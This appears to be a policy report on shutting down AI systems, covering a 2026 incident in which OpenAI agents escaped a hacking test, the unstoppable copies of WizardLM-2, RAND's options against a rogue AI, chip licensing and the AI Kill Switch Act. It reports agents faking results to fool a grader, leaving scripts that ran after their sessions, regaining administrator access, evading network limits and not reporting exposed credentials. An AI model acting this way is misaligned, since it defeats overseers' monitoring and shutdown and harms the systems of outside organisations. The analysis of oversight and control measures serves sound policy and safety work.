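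Agents did try to deceive the software that graded them. At least 7% of the records METR's investigators examined contained faked results, in which an agent seemed to run one command but had run another, or none. All the fakes they found were small tests of the technique, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated grader rather than people. But an operator may rely on the same sort of record to confirm that an agent has stopped.

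No agent told a human what was happening. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, although many had written that the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its job. This gives companies little reason to expect that their agents will report one another.

These findings are limited because the three people investigating had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read most of the material. There was far too much for them to read in six days. They noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

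### Pausing and restarting

OpenAI later paused work that had not been part of the July test. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning intended for deployment on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

The restart did not go smoothly. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, rather than to the 20 September incident. The wider pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in November.

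Anthropic also stopped some of its work. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has since resumed the evaluations.

OpenAI's stated conditions for restarting were about safeguards. In its technical report, it described approving each kind of work separately, with network limits, monitoring and review. In September it promised to resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. In stating these conditions, OpenAI did not mention competitors or the value of further training. Either could still have influenced it, since it released Astra in September, in a market where a few weeks' delay can lose a company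 customers. But no public evidence shows that competition decided the dates.

OpenAI makes a safety argument for restarting the tests. It runs tests like ExploitGym without the usual safeguards to learn, before release, what a model can do and to design protections to match. If it stopped testing but kept releasing models, customers would receive models whose capabilities nobody had measured. A pause in testing therefore makes most sense together with a pause in release, which is roughly what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

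OpenAI also changed its rule for when to stop. Software now monitors the reasoning and actions of many of its agents, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging something worrying. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

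OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The company made this estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. The change of rule may matter more, since staff did receive an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Under the new rule, staff in that position would have to show that continuing was safe. This will stop some harmless experiments, but mistakenly stopping an internal test does less harm than mistakenly stopping almost anything else an AI company runs.

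### Emergency controls for agents

The UK's NCSC published its advice on agents on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, pending formal guidance. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It also wants them to log what agents do, so that staff can trace each action to a specific system or user. In July, OpenAI's staff had to reconstruct much of this record from files the agents had left behind.

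The July incident shows why, as the NCSC warned, an operator may have to cut an agent's network access and its link to the model as well as ending its process. Some agents wrote scripts to send information to the message board after their own runs had ended, and at least one worked. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that remained after earlier agents' processes had ended, and used them to regain administrator access.

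Cutting network access stops leftover software from reaching anyone outside but also interrupts legitimate work on the same machines. Cutting the connection to the model stops every agent that uses it, including those the operator has not found, as long as the operator knows about every copy of the model. OpenAI began ending agents' processes on 19 July, restricted their network access on 20 July and stopped all use of the main model on 25 July. Since that model had no customers, OpenAI could have stopped it first and investigated afterwards.

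## WizardLM-2: withdrawing weights that others have copied

OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every version of one model family on its own computers. A company that has published a model's weights can't do such a search, because the copies run on computers that it doesn't own and may not know about. Microsoft faced this problem in April 2024, when its researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within hours.

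### Published, deleted and reposted

A team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing developed WizardLM-2. They announced three sizes of the model on Hugging Face and claimed that the largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was highly competitive with GPT-4. They dated the release to Monday, 15 April. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* relays a report that puts it on Tuesday, perhaps only because of the time difference.

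Microsoft soon deleted the model from Hugging Face and GitHub. On 16 April the team apologised on X for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive text and which Microsoft required before any release. In the post, which Android Authority reproduces, the researchers explained that they hadn't released a model for months, didn't know the new procedure and were completing the test quickly. Nobody had found the model to be dangerous when Microsoft deleted it.

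The model was up for only a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, but several people downloaded it in that time and uploaded it again. The file history on Hugging Face shows that the user alpindale posted a copy of the largest model on 16 April, the day of the apology.

That copy was still up in July 2026. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* lists 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though this isn't a count of people, since one program can download the same files many times. Companies also ran the model for paying customers. Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* listed alpindale's copy in May 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to companies that host models, and its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that no provider has offered the model there since 18 November 2026, but gives no reason. The model was very old by then, and the hosts had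 probably run out of customers for it.

People could still pay to use WizardLM-2 about 31 months after Microsoft withdrew it, though it may not have been available the whole time. By comparison, OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 21 months.

### Why deleting the original did not stop the copies

A downloaded copy is a complete working model. WizardLM-2 8x22B has 141 billion weights, which take up about 282 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can download them in under 40 minutes, so a few hours was enough time to copy them. Free software can then load the files onto chips and run the model.

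Anyone who has downloaded WizardLM-2 can run it without Microsoft. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, every request had to pass through a service run by Anthropic or one of its partners, which could refuse it. Requests to a downloaded model need never leave the owner's computer. Microsoft has no account to close, and it may not know that the owner has a copy.

One person who reposts the files can undo the deletion. Suppose 200 people downloaded the model before it was deleted, and each had a 2% chance of reposting it. The chance that none of them would repost it is 0.98^200, or about 2%. Deleting a model also draws attention to it, which presumably makes people more eager to share it.

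People can alter a copy before they pass it on. On Hugging Face, another user shared compressed versions of WizardLM-2, some of which store each weight in about four bits and take up roughly a quarter of the original space. Someone else might tune the model to stop refusing certain requests. A hosting site that looked only for exact duplicates would miss these altered files.

Searching by name can fail too. OctoAI, a company that hosted models, launched WizardLM-2 just as Microsoft was withdrawing it. Microsoft's researchers had made WizardLM-2 by tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weights model from the French company Mistral AI. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to offer the best tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B under that name over time. OctoAI explained the name to its customers, but an official who searched its list for "WizardLM" would have found nothing.

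The licence gave Microsoft little help. The reposted copy carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives anyone irrevocable copyright permission to use, change and redistribute the files, even commercially. Microsoft could perhaps have argued that researchers who had skipped a required approval had no authority to grant the licence. The copy was still on Hugging Face two years later, so if Microsoft made that argument to the site, it didn't succeed.

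A government that still wanted to get rid of the model could order Hugging Face to delete every copy it hosts. This would make the model harder to find, but existing copies elsewhere would keep running. The government could also ban people from using the model. Most companies would obey, and anyone caught breaking the ban could be prosecuted, but a criminal's copy would still work. To shut the model down completely, someone would have to find every computer running it and stop each one or persuade its owner to do so. Removal and a ban may still be worthwhile because they would reduce the number of users.

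Developers also can't learn from how people use private copies. Cursor can retrain Composer several times a day because it sees how programmers react, but a copy of WizardLM-2 on somebody's own machine sends Microsoft no interaction data. If Microsoft found a fault, it could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it. Outsiders may improve an open model and share the result, which is a benefit, but the developer can't justify keeping these copies in use by saying it learns from them.

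### Users whom nobody can cut off

Some people want open weights because a developer can't withdraw them once others have copied them, as Microsoft couldn't with WizardLM-2. Fable 5's customers lost the model overnight when a government wrote to its developer. A company with its own copy and its own chips would not have. If GPT-4o's weights had been open, the people who grieved for it could have kept the exact version they liked.

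A model's independence from its developer can also help people defend themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can, and thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

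Papadatos has the stronger argument about victims that are slow to update, such as hospitals, which may be running old software no matter what tools exist. But a security team needs a model that will work on attack code during an attack. Strict filters on a hosted model may block that work, as Fable 5's classifiers blocked many harmless requests, and the provider may suspend the model.

To be fully independent, someone running an open model needs their own hardware as well as the weights. If they rent servers, the company that owns those servers can still shut the model down, even though the developer no longer controls it.

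### How far the copies are behind

WizardLM-2 is now badly out of date, and its remaining copies pose little danger by the standards of 2026. Newer open models are far more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weights models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

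The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months in its earlier evaluations. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag had grown again.

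CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months before it. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Stronger safeguards would not have solved this. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that an open model's safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the model.

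Epoch AI's researchers tested this ability on Firefox. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

These lags limit what a government can achieve by stopping a hosted model. If open models stay six or seven months behind on hacking, weights with the abilities that Fable 5 had in June 2026 would be public around the start of 2027, and a letter to Anthropic could not affect them. The June order could at best have given defenders some months to repair their software.

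A developer can dependably stop an open model only before publishing its weights. It could first offer the model as a hosted service for a few months, while the model can still be withdrawn, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. This would have given Microsoft plenty of time to notice that it had missed a test. A hosted trial would be less likely to reveal what people can do by altering the weights, so researchers would have to test that separately.

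### Cloud companies and chips that need a licence

Large models need expensive chips, which many users of open models rent from cloud companies. A cloud company can stop a copy running on its machines by closing the customer's account or cutting the power. But it first has to know what the customer is running, and it would have trouble telling a renamed and altered model from any other large computation unless it inspected work that customers expect to be private.

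It also has no power over machines it doesn't own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. Developers tend to optimise small models for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. Even so, a government that supervised every data centre would miss much of what people can run at home.

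The alternative is to put the control in the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes "on-chip governance". It was published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The three wanted security features on AI chips to support export controls, which they considered weak on their own. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes related ideas, including chips that report their location and "offline licensing".

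A licensed chip would work for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation and then need a new digital licence, which the chip could verify by its signature. If the issuer refused to renew the licence, the chip would stop or slow down when the old one ran out. Nobody would have to find the copy of the model or send it a command.

A chip whose licence the issuer refuses to renew stops only when its current licence expires. With 30-day licences that expire on different dates, a chip would keep running for 15 days on average after the issuer decided to refuse it, and for up to 30. In Nitzberg's version, a chip needs a message every minute, so it would stop almost at once. But a broken cable or a fault at the issuer's office would also stop it, so a hospital might reasonably prefer the longer licence.

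Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, declined to comment when the proposal was published, according to an article republished by CNAS (2024). In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, firmly opposed kill switches in chips. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology.

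Nvidia also has a commercial motive, since foreign customers won't want chips that Washington can turn off, but the security objection is serious. It applies most directly to a chip that obeys a remote command to stop, because anyone who could forge the command could disable a data centre. Licences replace that weakness with another, since a thief who stole the signing key could keep banned chips running, and whoever controlled the issuing office could shut down everybody else's.

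Fist compared on-chip controls with the seismometers that nuclear test treaties rely on. The comparison suits a chip that reports its location better than one that turns itself off, because a seismometer can detect a forbidden test but can't prevent it. Nvidia's AI chips already contain secure cryptographic modules that designers could build on. But people could run open models for years on chips sold without a licensing mechanism.

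### RAND's options for an AI beyond control

If the police know who is misusing a copy of a model, they can seize the computer. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer considers a much worse situation, in which an AI system has spread around the world, is no longer under anyone's control and is about to cause a catastrophe. The paper assesses three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

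The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless, metal-sided building weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded in this way, but power lines are exposed. The attack could therefore wreck the electricity grid that people depend on and leave many of the AI's chips intact, although the chips would be of little use without electricity. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate.

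Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, because financial systems, public safety and infrastructure control all rely on it. Vermeer examined three ways to shut it down.

| Target | What the United States would have to control | How an AI might keep communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Nearly all the large backbone networks, most of them probably foreign | New routes through smaller or private networks |
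| The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations behind the 13 root servers, nine of them American | Numerical addresses, which need no names |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 active or planned cables | Satellites and private connections |

Vermeer considers the domain name system the easier target, since the other three organisations are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the directory would keep most names working for about a day. The physical connections can't all be cut quickly enough to help, although disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

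Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. Each copy would keep running where it was, just as WizardLM-2 can run on an offline computer, and people would have to organise the search for the copies without the internet.

The remaining option is to send other software after the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI with enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might also escape control, but restricting it tightly might make it lose. Its biggest advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer would ideally build a kill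 switch into the vermin so that people could remove them afterwards, but he notes that the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis is therefore most important. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, which would do far less damage when people know where the AI is running. Governments that had agreed on plans beforehand could take many local measures at once, and would have less reason to consider the global ones.

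## The AI Kill Switch Act: who could order a shutdown

In June 2026 the US government had no law written for ordering the shutdown of an AI system in an emergency, so it used export rules against Fable 5. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives to fill that gap. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. The company's own staff would carry out the order. No official would be able to turn off a system directly, as Anadolu Agency explained.

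### Which companies would have to obey

The bill applies to AI systems whose developers used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service, an API or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

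The secretary would have to update the definitions, including these figures, within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The secretary would consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how developers make their weights available, among other things.

Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, pointed out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill's wording about incorporating a system makes it broader than state AI safety laws, many of which cover only the model. She doesn't expect the bill to reach ordinary businesses that use ChatGPT, because so few companies earn $500 million from the technology. But a very successful software company could qualify through a product it had built on another developer's model. That company could turn off its product but not the model, which only the developer could stop.

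### What they would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each of these companies to maintain the ability to stop the system from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The companies would also have to report any serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

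The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the ability to slow a system down as a requirement, but under the bill the secretary would only have to consider requiring it.

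The bill sets no maximum time for a shutdown. A company would have to act "as soon as practicable" after an order, which could mean an hour for one company and ten days for another. The secretary could presumably set a limit in the rule, and probably should, because a shutdown that takes ten days would do little to stop an agent that is already breaking into computers. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these aren't due until 90 days after the deadline for the rule.

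### What would trigger an order

The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
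- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

Only the second kind requires anyone to suffer harm. A coding agent that hides a failed test from the software monitoring it is concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism, even if the only result is a bug. Cursor's Composer, which learned to ask questions because doing so avoided penalties for risky edits, was arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The secretary's order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the secretary could not order Composer shut down for asking too many questions. But the definitions are loose enough that an official looking for an incident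 could probably find one at any large AI company.

The bill's conditions for a shutdown are also too narrow because they require an incident to have happened already. Lieu's office, however, describes the power as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". If tests showed that a model on sale could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody had yet done so, the secretary would have no clear grounds to act.

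### From the order to the appeal

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the technical records of how the system ran). It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm to the secretary when it had complied. Officials would then verify this by inspecting the company's site or records, and the secretary would report to Congress.

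This check is one of the better parts of the bill. In July OpenAI thought it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running. An outside inspector might also have missed it, but someone other than the company would have been looking.

A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary, who had issued it, to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. Asking would not suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company got an answer. Within 60 days of the order, the company could also challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

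The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one once the company has fixed the fault. A company that had improved its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June, would depend on the secretary's discretion or on the court to have the order lifted.

After notice and a hearing, fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The weight of the larger fine would depend on the company's revenue. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. One that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine with less than four hours' revenue. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a rich company would find a court order much harder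 to ignore than a fine.

Under the bill, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as one if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late form or a broken log, but the exception covers the entire new law, including the emergency provisions. A company whose switch failed when the secretary ordered a shutdown might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within that time.

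### Where the bill stands

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists no recorded vote on it. The bill's cosponsors include one Republican besides Moran: Anna Paulina Luna of Florida.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce it again. His position will be stronger then, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and their party will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds majority Congress needs to override a veto.

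President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that kill switches were among the leading proposals, but that lawmakers had not agreed which ideas to include in a final law.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 episode, but the bill's text only partly supports this.

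The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal OpenAI had not intended, but they started in ExploitGym, an internal test, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. Anadolu Agency concluded that the attack would not necessarily have triggered the law, and Broadband Breakfast lists whether it would have as an open question.

The bill's text doesn't settle whether the exclusion applied. A lawyer for the government could reasonably argue that it did not, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and agents that have reached the public internet are no longer in one. OpenAI's lawyer would answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", without requiring a controlled environment, and that the agents were still working on the test when they attacked.

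Some exclusion is reasonable because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or blackmailing a fictional supervisor, and a company that had to treat each result as an emergency would run fewer of these tests. Congress could protect this testing and still limit the exclusion to tests that stay inside their controlled environment.

The requirement that a company offer the technology to others raises a separate problem, because most of the agents ran on a research model that no customer could use. If officials applied the conditions to each model separately, an order could not have covered that model. It might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, but Sol was a 2026 model with no revenue from the previous year. On a broader reading, OpenAI's older products would make it a covered company, and its duties would extend to every sufficiently expensive system it ran,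 including private ones. The broader reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, but a company facing $20 million a day would argue for the narrower one.

Even on the broader reading, no order could have stopped the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it until it was over. The bill would require companies to report incidents they learn of, but not to monitor their systems well enough to detect them. An order could have helped afterwards, when some ExploitGym runs were still going and OpenAI was still looking for copies of the model.

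The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. The drafters therefore can't have been reacting to the break-in, despite the concerns relayed in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. The timing may also explain why the text fits the incident so badly.

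### Would it have covered Fable 5 and WizardLM-2?

Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the revenue test applied to each model separately, Anthropic would have had no duties regarding Fable 5 until January 2027. Developers replace their models so often that many would be near retirement before the law applied to them, and people know least about the faults of new models. If the test applied to Claude models as a group, Anthropic would almost certainly have passed it. The secretary could clarify which reading is correct in the first update of the definitions.

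An incident is harder to find. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained code that exploited a known flaw. Nobody had died, there was no report of $100 million in damage, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor. The government could have argued that a model that helps with an attack its developer tried to block is pursuing an unintended goal. That argument is weak, since Fable 5 was doing what its users asked, and the researchers' work may also have counted as structured testing. The government's stated fear, that foreign military intelligence might use the model, is not on the list of incidents.

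So the secretary probably could not have ordered the suspension under this bill. The bill does not change the export rules, so the Commerce Department would still have had those. But if an incident had qualified, the procedure would have been better than the one Anthropic faced in June. The order would have concerned the model's behaviour instead of its users' nationality, so Anthropic could have complied by disabling a capability if that was proportionate. Congress would have received an explanation, and Anthropic would have known how to appeal.

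The bill would not cover Microsoft's WizardLM-2, because the people who still have copies do not meet its threshold of earning $500 million a year from them. Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written would not affect open-weights models, which he called a difficult problem.

The act's text does not exempt open weights. A cloud company that hosted a very expensive open model and earned more than $500 million from it would seem to meet every condition. The secretary could order that company to stop hosting the model, but its customers could then look for another host or download the weights.

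The duties therefore apply mainly to hosted models with many customers, which are the easiest systems to stop. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, although no law required it to have a kill switch. For companies like Anthropic, the power to order a shutdown would be a bigger change than the requirement to be able to carry one out.

### Why supporters want a law

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law currently guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. A company might gradually lose this ability as its systems spread across more data centres and customers, and might find out only in an emergency. An annual requirement backed by fines would give it a reason to keep checking.

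Supporters also want clear legal authority for a shutdown. The Commerce Department's power to suspend Fable 5 was doubtful, and officials who have to stretch a law in an emergency may be delayed or lose in court. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, adds that in controlled tests models have tried to disable their own oversight. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, another campaign group, supports the bill but thinks that addressing the risk of human extinction will take more than this legislation.

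The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. That shows broad support for the first half of the bill. It is weaker evidence of support for the second half, since a voter can want every AI company to have a switch without wanting the homeland security secretary to decide when to use it.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, expects that developers who can stop their agents will sell them to more cautious customers. He compares the requirement to brakes, which allow people to drive fast. Bhargava's experience gives this some support, because some companies already ask AI vendors for similar controls in their contracts. But if customers demand a switch and vendors profit from supplying one, the market will provide many switches without a law. A legal duty would add something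 where the harm would fall on strangers, because customers have less reason to pay to prevent it.

### Objections to a mandated switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that companies tend to meet government standards and go no further. A government standard would therefore create "a sort of false baseline of safety", he argued, when companies might otherwise have competed to be safer.

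If the law required only that a switch exist, a company under commercial pressure could point to that minimum and relax its own stricter rules. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after a serious alert, for example, is already stricter than anything in the bill. To address this, the bill has the secretary revise the requirements every year, but that helps only if the department knows what good practice looks like and is willing to demand it.

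Thierer also compares AI with commercial drones. He blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of an American drone industry, while China took a more permissive approach and came to dominate the market. The comparison doesn't fit this bill very well, because developers would not need approval before releasing a model. Lieu made a similar point in August, saying the bill would not slow down how companies build their models and likening it to crash testing for cars. Bhargava expects opposition over cost, because the controls are burdensome to build and existing systems may lack them. Most of the basic controls already exist for hosted models, but finer ones, such as a way to disable a single capability without affecting the rest, could be expensive.

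His worry about misuse is more serious. People use chatbots to find information and to write, so the power to turn one off is also a power over speech. Thierer called a mandated switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could look for an unintended goal or a concealed action to justify a shutdown, and the loose definitions would make that easier. The sponsors' announcement does not discuss such abuse. The proportionality requirement, the report to Congress and the right to go to court give some protection, but the order would stay in force while the company waited for a ruling, and an election might be over by then. Tighter definitions and an expiry date would reduce the danger without weakening the response to a real emergency.

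Attackers could also target the switch itself. According to Reason, the sponsors of an "internet kill switch" abandoned it in 2010 partly because central control could create a single point of failure. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this risk because each company would keep its own controls, most of which it already has. Still, attackers would have reason to steal a control that reliably stops every copy of a model, since they could use it for sabotage or extortion. In July OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that monitored them. Attackers could also forge a shutdown order, and the bill does not specify how a company would check that an order was genuine.

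A genuine order could also harm other people. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the question of how businesses that depend on these models would keep operating. The sponsors anticipated some of this, since the bill mentions backups and earlier versions and requires a notice to users, but a notice does little to help a business that has no alternative ready. Bhargava advises companies to decide for themselves when they would slow down or stop an AI product, so they can limit the risk without crippling a technology they have paid for.

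Finally, a shutdown order may not work when it is needed. Thierer thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately to stop a cyberattack. DW wrote that the government would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Fines and inspections can make a company cooperate, but it can still act only as fast as its engineers can. An escaped agent may also require the coordinated response that Feldgoise and colleagues describe. An order under this bill would go only to the company that operates the AI system, so a network company that could block the agent's traffic would have no duty under the order to do so.

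In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object to kill switch proposals as a group because they think it remains dangerously unclear who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 does name a person who decides, but it is much vaguer about what counts as an incident.

### Other bills and other governments

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The developer would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that the requirement was so broad it would cover search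 engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He suggested a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Representative Tom Kean has introduced kill switch legislation in the House.

Leaving the decision to developers removes Thierer's worry about government abuse. But Kennedy's bill would have made no difference on 12 June, when Anthropic had a working switch and did not want to use it.

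The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would give officials more power than Lieu's bill. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers internal use, so it could have been applied to OpenAI's research model, and the secretary could act before an incident occurred. But the secretary would have to predict a catastrophe, which leaves more room for error and abuse than judging whether one has begun.

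Two other bills address related problems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways for organisations to discover and control the agents they run. Such tools are closer to what OpenAI lacked in July than a kill switch is. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI, and one of its criteria is whether a system can keep running when a human tries to shut it down.

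California nearly enacted a shutdown rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes the protests of the largest AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. The FRONTIER Act might limit what he can do, because as introduced it would stop states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would oppose a federal standard that prevented states from going further.

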